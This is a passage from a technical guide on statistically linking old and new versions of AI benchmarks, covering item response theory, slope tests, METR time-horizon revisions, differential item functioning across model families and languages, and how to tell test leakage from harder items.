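These results show that separate fits can closely reproduce a joint one. They are weaker evidence that the scale stayed fixed, because both analyses assume that the shared items as a group were as hard at the end of the year as at the start. If many of them had leaked and become easier by the same amount, dropping the worst-fitting tenth would not have revealed it, and both analyses would have shown candidates improving.

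## Linking two benchmark versions through models that took both

AI models can take both sets without fatigue, so their scores can link the sets even if the sets share no items. Psychometricians call this *common-person linking*.

Models also have disadvantages as test takers. A panel may have only a dozen of them, several from the same company or built on the same base model. Companies withdraw old models, so the ones that took the old set may be unavailable by the time the new set is ready.

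### Aligning two separate fits

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used common-person linking in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* on five public benchmarks, with answers from at least 3,467 models for each. Fitting three-parameter curves to a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation, so they split each benchmark into parts of at least 100 items and fitted each part separately. Because every model had answered every part, they could put the parts on one scale by matching the mean and standard deviation of the models' results.

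The same method works for an old and a new set. In the earlier example, the old difficulties were −1, 0 and 1 and the new ones were 0, 1 and 2, but fitting each set separately centred both on zero. Suppose the same three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 in the old fit and −1, 0 and 1 in the new one. To make their abilities match, the evaluator adds 1 to every ability and difficulty in the new fit, which returns the new difficulties to 0, 1 and 2.

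Li and colleagues dropped items that more than 95% of models solved and items that barely separated strong models from weak ones. This left 5,600 of about 10,000 items in HellaSwag. Dropping these items is sensible for shortening a test, but when comparing two sets it carries the same risk as dropping items that no model solves.

Li and colleagues also tested their curves on unfamiliar models, using ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. They gave each model a short test and predicted its score on the full set. The average error was 3.2 points for models chosen at random. It rose to 4.4 points for 321 Mixtral-family models when the fit excluded that family, and to the same level for 322 newer models when the fit used only models from before May 2024. The curves still predicted scores fairly well, but an increase of about a point matters if the margin is 2 points.

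### Adding new items to a fixed scale

Fitting everything again whenever a new set arrives causes two problems. The work grows with each set, and the scale shifts, so abilities recorded last year are no longer comparable with this year's. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), avoid both with *fixed parameter calibration*, a standard method in educational testing:

1. Fit item curves to the reference models' answers to the old set.
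2. Group the old items into clusters with similar curves, and choose the most typical item from each cluster as an anchor.
3. Run reference models on the new set and fit its items, while holding the anchors' curves fixed.
4. Choose anchors from the new set in the same way, and keep those fixed from then on.
5. Run any later model on the anchors alone, estimate its ability, and predict its score on each full set.

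Suppose three anchors have fixed difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Under the one-parameter curve, a model that solves two of them has an estimated ability of about 0.8. If half of the models at that level solve a new item, its difficulty is also about 0.8 on the old set's scale.

Habba and colleagues tested the method on 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. They added the datasets one at a time, in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 points on average, and the error didn't build up as they added more datasets.

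The anchors have to cover the full range of items. When Habba and colleagues chose the items that best separated strong models from weak ones, the errors were much larger because those items were too similar. The method also needs enough reference models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable at around 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, perhaps because its subjects are more alike than the leaderboard's six datasets.

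With 100 items per dataset, the method isn't much better than drawing items at random and averaging the results. On the leaderboard, its predicted rankings correlated at 0.94 with the full rankings, compared with 0.91 for random items. On MMLU, both reached 0.98, but some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so 100 items include every question in those subjects. The method's advantage on the leaderboard is clearer with 25 items, where its correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for random items.

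These results show that the method can predict scores, but not that any two of the datasets are equally hard. The method doesn't require equal difficulty, since it can predict a model's 90% on an easy set as well as its 40% on a hard one. An evaluator who wants to know whether the new set is as hard as the old one still has to compare the expected scores from the fitted curves.

Habba and colleagues also give each model several abilities instead of one, so an item no longer has a single position on a difficulty scale. Estimating several abilities takes a lot of data. Li and colleagues checked TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimates up to 15 abilities per model using data from 395 models. Its misfit statistic was in the hundreds on every benchmark. Anything above 0.1 counts as poor, so values this large suggest that the fit failed completely.

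### The slope test

A simpler test uses only total scores. The evaluator runs each reference model on both sets and fits a straight line:

g(new score) = intercept + slope × g(old score)

Here g is a transformation such as the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of items a model gets right. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean the sets give the same scores. A slope of 1 with a nonzero intercept means the new set is harder or easier by a constant amount on the scale of g. With any other slope, the difference depends on how strong the model is.

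The test would detect the mismatch between sets A and B from the earlier example, even though their average difficulties are equal. Four models with abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 give a slope of about 0.5 on the logit scale, because the difficulties in B are more spread out, which makes its scores rise more slowly with ability.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) shows that the result depends on the transformation, using the scores of six models that took both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The table's middle column shows what happens when every item becomes harder by exactly one logit, for three models that scored 50%, 73% and 88% on the old set.

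| Scale | Slope for a pure one-logit shift | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Probit (normal curve) | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Percentage | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.75 | 1.98 |

On the percentage scale, the stronger models appear to lose less only because their scores on the old set are close to 100% and have less room to differ. The same effect could make progress look slightly faster on the new ImageNet set than on the old one. MMLU-Pro therefore looks like a constant shift on the logit and probit scales but not on the other two.

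The logit is a good default for right-or-wrong items because it matches the one-parameter curve, but it isn't exact when models can guess correctly. MMLU has four answer options per question and MMLU-Pro has up to ten, so the chance of a lucky guess falls from 25% to about 10%. For two models with abilities of 0 and 2, and items of difficulty 0, that change alone would raise the slope of MMLU-Pro logits against MMLU logits from 1 to 1.06.

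Costa's 95% interval for the logit slope is wide, from 0.79 to 1.16. Based on the corresponding 90% interval, about 0.84 to 1.12, the slope would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 but not one with a margin of 0.15. Even a constant shift wouldn't mean the two tests measure the same thing. Costa notes that MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the reasoning they require, and treats the comparison as a stress test rather than equating.

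### METR's two sets of tasks

A revision by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, shows how much the choice of models can matter. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. The total rose from 170 to 228.

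A time horizon already adjusts for difficulty, because a model gets a longer horizon for solving tasks that take people longer. If human time were a perfect measure of difficulty for models, new tasks would change the horizons only by chance. METR published horizons on both versions for seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
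| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On a logarithmic scale, a line fitted to these figures has a slope of 1.26, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 1.45. On the fitted line, the two versions give the same horizon at about one hour. A horizon of 10 minutes on the old version corresponds to about 6 minutes on the new one, and a horizon of 4 hours corresponds to nearly 6 hours.

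Costa found a slope of 1.21, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The difference is probably due to a correction that METR made in March 2026, before Costa collected the data. METR (2026) explains that a mistake in its statistical model had made strong models' horizons too long and had tended to make weak models' horizons too short. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would reduce the slope.

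Both intervals exclude 1, but the evidence for a real stretch is weaker than that suggests because it depends on the two GPT-4 versions, which are closely related and both far below the other five models. Costa left out one model at a time and got slopes between 1.13 and 1.28, but this always kept at least one GPT-4 version in the fit. Without either, METR's January figures give a slope of 1.03, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5. The remaining five horizons are 23% longer on average, which is consistent with a constant shift.

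The GPT-4 versions also fall in a range where horizons are hard to estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to convert human time into difficulty for models. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot there. Fithian concludes that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The logarithm of human time is therefore not an even scale of difficulty, and a slope on it can reflect the scale as well as the tasks.

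The revision also made AI progress look faster. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131. A slope of 1.26 would be enough to explain this drop, since 165 / 1.26 is 131, though the two estimates use somewhat different models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and three models on the new tasks with both. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software. On the new tasks, the differences were very small. METR concluded that the software explained relatively little of the overall change.

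METR changed its measurements again in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. A single line can't link two versions reliably if the newer one adds a different skill and models differ in how good they are at it.

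### How many models the slope test needs

With six or seven models, the test can miss large differences. Costa calculated that the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for the METR and MMLU comparisons to each have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two sets are equally difficult for a model that scores 50%, a slope of 1.25 on the logit scale changes other models' scores by up to 5 points, and a slope of 1.1 changes them by up to about 2 points. Detecting a slope of 1.1 with the same reliability would take about 23 models for the MMLU comparison and 31 for METR's, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

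Increasing the spread is more efficient than adding similar models. The standard error of the slope is

standard error = scatter around the line / (spread of old scores × √n)

where n is the number of models. Doubling the spread has the same effect on the standard error as quadrupling the number of models. By the same calculation, a panel with twice the spread would need only about 8 models for the MMLU comparison and 10 for METR's.

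Very high and very low scores are noisy on the logit scale. With 500 items, the standard error is about 0.09 logits at a score of 50% and about 0.32 at 98%. Models that score between about 10% and 90% on both sets are therefore the most useful for linking the two versions.

### Linking many benchmarks at once

The slope test needs models that took both sets. The research group Epoch AI also links benchmarks that have few or no models in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model one capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness:

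score = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

This applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its steepness depends on how widely its items vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its steepness to 1.

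Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five model-benchmark combinations were missing. Their method works around these gaps by linking benchmarks through the models they share. If some models took benchmarks X and Y, and others took Y and Z, then X and Z can be placed on the same scale. To keep the links strong, they used only models with scores on more than three benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks for its published index of model capabilities.

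For two versions of one benchmark, the formula gives the line used in the slope test. On the logit scale, the slope is the new version's steepness divided by the old version's, and the intercept is the new version's steepness times the difference in difficulty (old minus new). If the two versions have the same difficulty and steepness, every model has the same expected score on both.

The method assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. Epoch AI found some evidence for this, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A panel of mostly Claude models would therefore make a new coding set look too easy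 relative to other benchmarks.

The formula also lets scores run from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the minimum on multiple-choice tests and wrong answer keys lower the maximum. Many of the scores come from outside sources that ran different models with different software. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

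The scale is too rough for checking a replacement set. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. If scores on such a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, a typical prediction is off by about 11 points. That is accurate enough to track large improvements over several years, but not to show that two sets match to within 2 points.

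### Choosing a panel

An evaluator should plan the panel before the old set is retired. Most importantly, the models should be spread evenly from weak to strong. Two weak models far from the rest can determine the slope, as the GPT-4 versions did, which makes it impossible to tell whether the relationship is a straight line or a curve. Models in between would show any bend.

The panel also needs several model families, because related models tend to fall on the same side of the line. Twelve models from three families of four give about as much information as five unrelated models if deviations from the line have a correlation of 0.5 within each family. An evaluator with a fixed budget learns more from testing one model in each of several families than from testing many models in a single family. Fitting item curves takes many more models than fitting a line, and in the study by Habba and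 colleagues even 25 weren't always enough.

The models used for linking have to remain available. METR measured 33 models on its original tasks but only 14 on the revised ones. Some of the missing models were no longer available to the public, some would have needed major software changes, and others were too far behind the leading models to be worth the effort. If a model's weights are downloadable, an evaluator can save an exact copy with its settings and software and keep running it after it is withdrawn. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of such models. Evaluators still need stronger closed models at the top of the range, and should run them on both sets while they are available.

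Finally, ordinary regression ignores errors in the old scores, which pull the slope towards zero. If these errors make up 10% of the variation in old scores across the panel, a true slope of 1.1 comes out as 0.99, hiding a real difference. *Deming regression* corrects this by allowing for errors in both scores, provided the evaluator can estimate their relative size. In METR's case, assuming equal and independent errors raises the slope only from 1.26 to 1.27, because the horizons of the seven models differ so widely. The correction can be much larger in a panel of similar models.

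Running each model several times on both sets reduces these errors and shows how large they are. The evaluator can then convert the fitted line back into percentages. For example, with an intercept of −0.1 and a slope of 1.05 on the logit scale, we would expect a model that scores 80% on the old set to score 79.5% on the new one, and one that scores 30% to score about 27%. The evaluator should compare the 90% intervals for these differences with the margin at each level of ability that matters.

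## Checking that the match holds for every kind of model

Two sets can be equally hard for every reference model but not for a later model. The item curves give each item a single difficulty for all models, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 items in the new set require reading a table, and all the reference models read tables well. For them, every item in both sets has difficulty 0, so the sets match. A later model has an ability of 0 but reads tables badly, which makes those 20 items one logit harder for it. Its chance of answering each one correctly falls from 50% to 27%, so we'd expect it to score 50% on the old set and about 45% on the new one.

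Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning* (DIF). An item has DIF if it is harder for one group than for another group of the same ability. Without the condition on ability, an item could count as having DIF just because one group is stronger. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF, shows that two groups can have significantly different total scores even when no item is biased.

### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

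The usual test for DIF compares a *reference group* with a *focal group* among test takers who have similar scores:

1. Give each test taker a matching score, such as the number of other items they got right.
2. Sort the test takers into bands with similar matching scores.
3. In each band, count the right (A) and wrong (B) answers in the reference group and the right (C) and wrong (D) answers in the focal group.
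4. For each band, calculate A × D / T and B × C / T, where T is the number of test takers in the band.
5. Add up each quantity over the bands, and divide the first total by the second.

The result is an odds ratio. It shows how many times higher the odds of a right answer are in the reference group than among equally able members of the focal group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Here is one item, with 100 models from family P as the reference group and 100 from family Q as the focal group:

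| Band | P right (A) | P wrong (B) | Q right (C) | Q wrong (D) | A × D / T | B × C / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 4.29 | 2.14 |
| Middle | 18 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 4.80 | 2.80 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 38 | 12 | 2.91 | 1.63 |
| All | 55 | 45 | 57 | 43 | 12.00 | 6.57 |

The ratio is 12.00 / 6.57, or about 1.8. Family Q does worse on the item within every band. It does slightly better overall, with 57% right against 55%, only because more of its models are strong.

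Exam boards multiply the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35 to put it on the delta scale, so a ratio of 1.8 becomes −1.4. A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group after adjusting for ability, according to NAEP's technical documentation. One unit is about 0.43 logits, so this item is about 0.6 logits harder for family Q, which lowers the chance of a right answer by up to 15 percentage points.

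NAEP's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* sorts items into three categories:

| Category | Value on the delta scale, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|
| A (no DIF) | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B (weak DIF) | Everything between A and C |
| C (strong DIF) | Above 1.5, and significantly above 1.0 |

The item in the example is in category A because its 95% interval runs from −3.0 to +0.2. With twice as many models and the same percentages, the value would be significant and the item would move to category B. A panel of a dozen models is therefore far too small to test single items this way.

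Even exam boards with large samples fail to flag some items that they should. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often has a low detection rate. For example, an item whose true value is 1.5 gives an estimate above 1.5 only about half the time, however many people take it. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, concludes that when a board flags only about 5% of items, many of the flags could be false alarms.

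Items with DIF also distort the matching score. Boards can *refine* the score by removing the flagged items and running the test again. Zwick found that this helps when most of the DIF favours the same group, but that it can hurt detection when the DIF is balanced. If nobody knows which pattern to expect, Zwick recommends refining.

An evaluator with a replacement set should take the matching score from the old set, provided the models haven't memorised it. If every new item is 0.4 logits harder for family Q, a matching score from the new set will hide this, because family Q will just look weaker. A score from the old set reveals the difference, but 0.4 logits is only 0.94 on the delta scale, so every item still falls in category A even though the family loses up to 10 points on the set. Conversely, ten items with a strong DIF of −2 in a set of 500 lower the total score by less than half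 a point. The match depends on the sum of the DIF over all the items, and on whether the old set has the same sum.

### People and chatbots on the same exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used these methods to compare chatbots with people. They tested six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on two exams that people had already taken. One was a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 students. The other was the 40-item quantitative part of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 candidates. Each chatbot took each exam 20 times.

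The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged 17 of the chemistry items and 29 of the entrance-exam items. Zeinfeld and colleagues also used logistic regression, which flagged 10 items on each exam:

log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

Here b₂ measures a group difference that is the same at every score, and b₃ measures one that changes with the score. Mantel–Haenszel can miss a difference that favours one group among weak test takers and the other among strong ones.

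Both methods flagged the same 20 items, but their published labels disagree on every item about whether chatbots or students have the advantage. One table probably has its labels reversed. The raw results for each item are available in chemistry, and they agree with the regression's labels. On one item that the regression labels as easier for chatbots, 98% of the chatbots' answers and 48% of the students' were right. On another that it labels as harder for chatbots, 37% of the chatbots' answers and 78% of the students' were right.

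To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people, 50 times per exam. On the entrance exam, Mantel–Haenszel flagged an item in about 3% of the 2,000 tests, which is about as often as a test at the 5% level is supposed to make errors. Zeinfeld and colleagues still judged it to be noisy because it flagged many items once or twice. The regression flagged no items on that exam. On the chemistry test, the regression repeatedly flagged three items that barely correlated with the rest of the test, so they recommend using it only on items with a correlation of at least 0.2.

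The 120 answer sheets per exam come from six models run 20 times each, and 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent test takers. The flags may therefore reflect quirks of those six models, a bigger problem that their check can't detect.

Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons. The chatbots did better than students of the same overall ability on an item that tempts students to think table salt consists of atoms, and on one that tracks concentration through several dilutions. They did worse on diagrams that leave out the solvent molecules, on questions whose wording only implies an assumption, and on long calculations. If a replacement set had ten extra diagram questions that people found no harder than the items they replaced, it would match the old set for people but not for these chatbots.

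### Equating the sets within each family

Total scores show a mismatch between groups with far fewer test takers than single items do. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measures of how much the conversion between two tests differs from one subgroup to another. If it differs a lot, the tests don't meet the requirement of population invariance. von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, give the formula for a score y on the new form:

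RMSD(y) = √( Σ w_c × (e_c(y) − e(y))² ) / σ

Here e_c(y) is the old-form equivalent of y when the board equates the forms within subgroup c alone, e(y) is the equivalent for the whole population, w_c is the subgroup's share of the population, and σ is the standard deviation of old-form scores. A value of 0.15 means the subgroups' conversions typically differ from the overall one by 15% of a standard deviation. A related measure, REMSD, summarises the differences over all scores.

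They applied it to men and women who took a 40-item licensing exam, with about 5,400 candidates on each form. Men scored about a point higher than women on both forms, but the relation between the forms is nearly the same for both groups. For example, a score of 30 on the new form converts to 28.7 on the old one whether the board uses only the men's results or only the women's.

The RMSD never went above 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.07 (half a point divided by the standard deviation of 7.17). However, the RMSD's standard error was as high as 0.10 at some scores, and at most scores its confidence interval extended past the threshold. The REMSD was 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02. Data from more than 10,000 candidates were therefore enough to support invariance over the whole score range, but not at most individual scores.

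When every model takes both sets, the simplest version of the measure uses each family's average change in score. If three families of equal weight lose 1, 2 and 6 points on the new set, the average loss is 3 points, and the root-mean-square difference from that average is 2.2 points. Dividing by a standard deviation of 15 points gives an RMSD of 0.14. Adding 3 points to every new score would leave the third family 3 points too low and the first 2 points too high. The evaluator should also report each family's change separately, because a family with a small weight hardly affects the RMSD.

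Comparing model families takes fewer items than comparing the sets' overall difficulty, because items that are hard for all models lower both families' scores and their effect cancels out. Suppose the difference between two families' pass rates varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.15, half the spread assumed earlier for pass rates themselves. With 500 items in each set, the standard error is 0.9 points for the difference between the two families' score changes from one set to the other, compared with 1.9 points for the overall difference between the sets.

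### Near-tied models that change places

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how much the choice of items can affect a comparison between model families. They used five benchmarks, each answered by between 1,823 and 5,000 models. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, and most were versions that different owners had uploaded.

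Zheng and Yang split the owners into two halves and used one half to estimate how much each item favours some families over others at equal ability. They kept the half of the items with the smallest differences, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and used these low-DIF items to score the models from the other half of the owners. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. For comparison, they also drew 1,000 random item subsets of the same size and mix.

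Zheng and Yang adjust for ability along many dimensions instead of one. The number of dimensions needed to predict answers well ranged from 8 on WinoGrande to 128 on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. They use these dimensions only to remove as much of the difference in ability as they can before looking for DIF, and don't interpret them as skills.

The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full benchmark and the low-DIF items. But many models that had been nearly tied changed places. These are the results for pairs from different families whose full scores were within 1 point:

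| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 points |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 points |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models are nearly tied, the one that leads on the full benchmark is only slightly more likely than not to lead on the low-DIF items. On WinoGrande, choosing items by DIF reversed the order of model pairs no more or less often than choosing them at random, which reversed a third of the pairs.

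Only part of this comes from differences between families. Near-tied models of the *same* family also changed places more often on low-DIF items than on random ones, by about 10 points in the four benchmarks with an effect. Pairs from different families showed an additional 7 to 18 points. The size of the effect also depends on how one adjusts for ability, and another method gave differences of 7.5 to 23.1 points in the four benchmarks instead of 16.9 to 28.6. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

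Unlike these subsets, a replacement set is not normally built from items picked for low DIF. The column for random items is therefore a better guide to how an ordinary replacement would behave. It is probably still too optimistic, because the random subsets were part of the full benchmark and a new set shares no items with the old one.

The low-DIF column matters when an evaluator filters the new items in a way that affects model families differently. For example, some evaluators discard every candidate item that a particular model can solve. This removes the items that suit that model's family and keeps those that suit others, so close comparisons between families could change even if the average difficulty is right.

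Zheng and Yang also found that the item effects were partly repeatable. Among the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half of the owners, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. To look for the kinds of content behind the differences, they had two language models label 250 pairs of high- and low-DIF items for features such as spatial or temporal content. No feature reliably distinguished the high-DIF items from the low-DIF ones, so an evaluator can't count on spotting high-DIF items by reading them.

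### The same items in several languages

Translation is a strong test of whether items keep their difficulty, because the content and models stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU items in 7, with about 100 models on each.

For the mathematics problems, agreement across languages on which items are hardest was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and values near 0 mean chance-level agreement. The rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.50, but it was 0.72 for German and Russian and only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Agreement on which items discriminate best was much lower, at about 0.18. On MMLU, difficulty was more stable in science and medicine (0.65) than in other subjects (0.56).

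A language can make all the items harder without changing their order. To separate this from DIF, the paper places each language on the English scale, using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as an anchor, and then tests the remaining items. On average, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items had shifted significantly relative to English. Swahili had the highest share on MMLU, at 69%. Averaged over both benchmarks, a shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 for items with significant DIF.

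These shifts are too large to ignore for single items, but much of their effect can cancel out in a total. On the mathematics problems, the average size of a shift was 1.14 logits. If such shifts were independent and equally likely to go either way, 250 of them would typically move the average difficulty by only 0.09 logits, which changes a score by about 2 points at most. Two sets can therefore match overall, as Choi and colleagues found for English and Korean puzzles, even if single items shift a lot. Shifts with a common cause, such as a term mistranslated in 30 problems, wouldn't cancel out.

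The paper can't show whether an item shifted because of a bad translation or because the models have less knowledge in that language. It suggests checking items one by one and retranslating or removing the ones that shift. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may perform better in Swahili or Telugu.

### New generations of models

Model families also change over time. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four lines of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through three generations each, on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores changed between successive generations by clearly more than chance would explain. This is a reason to test each new generation, but it isn't evidence of DIF, because scores also change when models get better or worse at everything.

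Li and colleagues found that predictions of scores were less accurate for newer models, which is closer to what an evaluator needs to know. This suggests that item curves become less accurate with time, though not dramatically. Keao Xu's *Benchmark drift* (2026), a Stanford course project, examines how stable item curves are across model generations and families on the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Zheng and Yang's comparison of related work, it only partly covers DIF between families and doesn't check its results on held-out models.

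DIF between generations is hard to test if the new models are all stronger than the old ones. A band in the Mantel–Haenszel table that contains only new models adds nothing to the result, because both of its products are zero. The six chatbots that Zeinfeld and colleagues tested fell into two clusters, with the newer versions well above the older ones.

Including small new models helps because some of them score no higher than large models from a year or two earlier. An evaluator can match these small models with older models that have similar scores, then check whether the new items are relatively harder for one generation. The strongest new models have no older counterparts with similar scores, so the evaluator has to assume that they resemble the smaller new models.

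### When the difference is a real skill

An item with DIF may still work well. If one model family is worse at reading tables, table items *should* be harder for it. NAEP reports that after its 2000 reading assessment, subject specialists reviewed the items with strong DIF, decided that none was biased, and removed none. Zheng and Yang accept that real differences in capability may remain after their adjustment, and say that their results don't justify removing items.

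Many benchmarks test several skills at once. The research institute Ai2 used a method called BenchMIRT to analyse safety benchmarks with 100 open-weight models. Some HarmBench questions were closely related to a general safety ability, but its copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of a famous song, were much less closely related to it. Two models could therefore be equally safe by most measures and still differ on the copyright questions.

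The reply is a good argument against calling an item unfair, but it doesn't make two sets comparable. In the example at the start of this section, the model does read tables badly, yet its score drops 5 points only because the evaluator changed the set. Anyone who concludes from the drop that the model got worse, or that it had memorised answers in the old set, will be wrong.

As with algebra and geometry, the remedy is to give both sets the same share of items that need the skill. Deleting table items from the new set alone would create another mismatch. To test whether a skill explains an item's DIF, the evaluator can match models on their scores for that skill instead of their total scores. If the difference between families disappears, the skill was the cause. But a score from only 20 table items is noisy, so some of the difference will remain, for the same reason that the ImageNet match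 failed.

Evaluators can't match skills they haven't thought of, so they also need evidence from model families that had no part in building the set. They can choose and calibrate the new items with some families, test the match on the others, and use the changes in the held-out families' scores to predict the change for an untested family. Suppose six held-out families change by −1.9, −0.8, +0.1, +0.4, +1.3 and +2.1 points. The average change is +0.2, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.0 to +1.4, so the sets pass with a margin of 2 points for the average family. But the 90% *prediction* interval for the next family runs from −2.9 to +3.3, which extends beyond that margin in both directions.

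The wider interval applies to next year's models, provided that the next family is no more unusual than these six. If the families really differ this much, testing more of them wouldn't shrink the interval to 2 points, and the evaluator would have to accept a wider margin or make the mix of skills in the two sets more similar.

Because the assumption gets weaker with time, the evaluator should keep the old set and run some models from each new generation on both sets. A model family whose change falls outside the margin may need its own conversion between the sets. But if newer models suddenly do much worse on the new set than on the old one, they may have trained on the old items, so the new items aren't necessarily harder for them.

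## Telling a harder new set from a leaked old one

Evaluators often replace a test set because they think it has leaked, so the models they use to compare the two sets may have memorised some of the old answers. An equally hard new set then looks harder. For any one model,

fall in score = difference in difficulty + memorisation

and a single fall can't determine both parts.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a gap that is easy to over-interpret. The model it tested solved 58.5% of the AIME competition problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The paper suggests that the new problems were harder or less familiar, because the model finished its reasoning on a smaller share of them and was right whenever it did finish. But remembering a problem could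 also help a model finish. On the older problems, the model was right 6.6% of the time even when it didn't finish, which the paper attributes to memorised answers. It got none of the 19 unfinished 2025 problems right, but even with a 6.6% chance of getting each one right, it would miss all 19 27% of the time.

To separate difficulty from memorisation, an evaluator needs other evidence, and each kind requires an assumption:

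| Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Models trained before the old set appeared | The difference in difficulty is the same for old and new models |
| People's results on both sets | The difference in difficulty is the same for people and models |
| The trend across many models | The models that determine the trend have memorised little |
| Items dated before and after a model's training cutoff | Items from the two periods are equally hard |

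### Subtracting a clean model's fall

Suppose a suspect model falls from 90% on the old set to 78% on the new one, and a model that can't have seen the old set falls from 80% to 75%. The *difference-in-differences* method, common in economics, uses the clean model's fall to estimate the difference in difficulty. Percentages are compressed near 100%, so it is better to compare the falls in logits:

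| Model | Old set | New set | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 90% (2.20 logits) | 78% (1.27 logits) | 0.93 logits |
| Clean | 80% (1.39 logits) | 75% (1.10 logits) | 0.29 logits |

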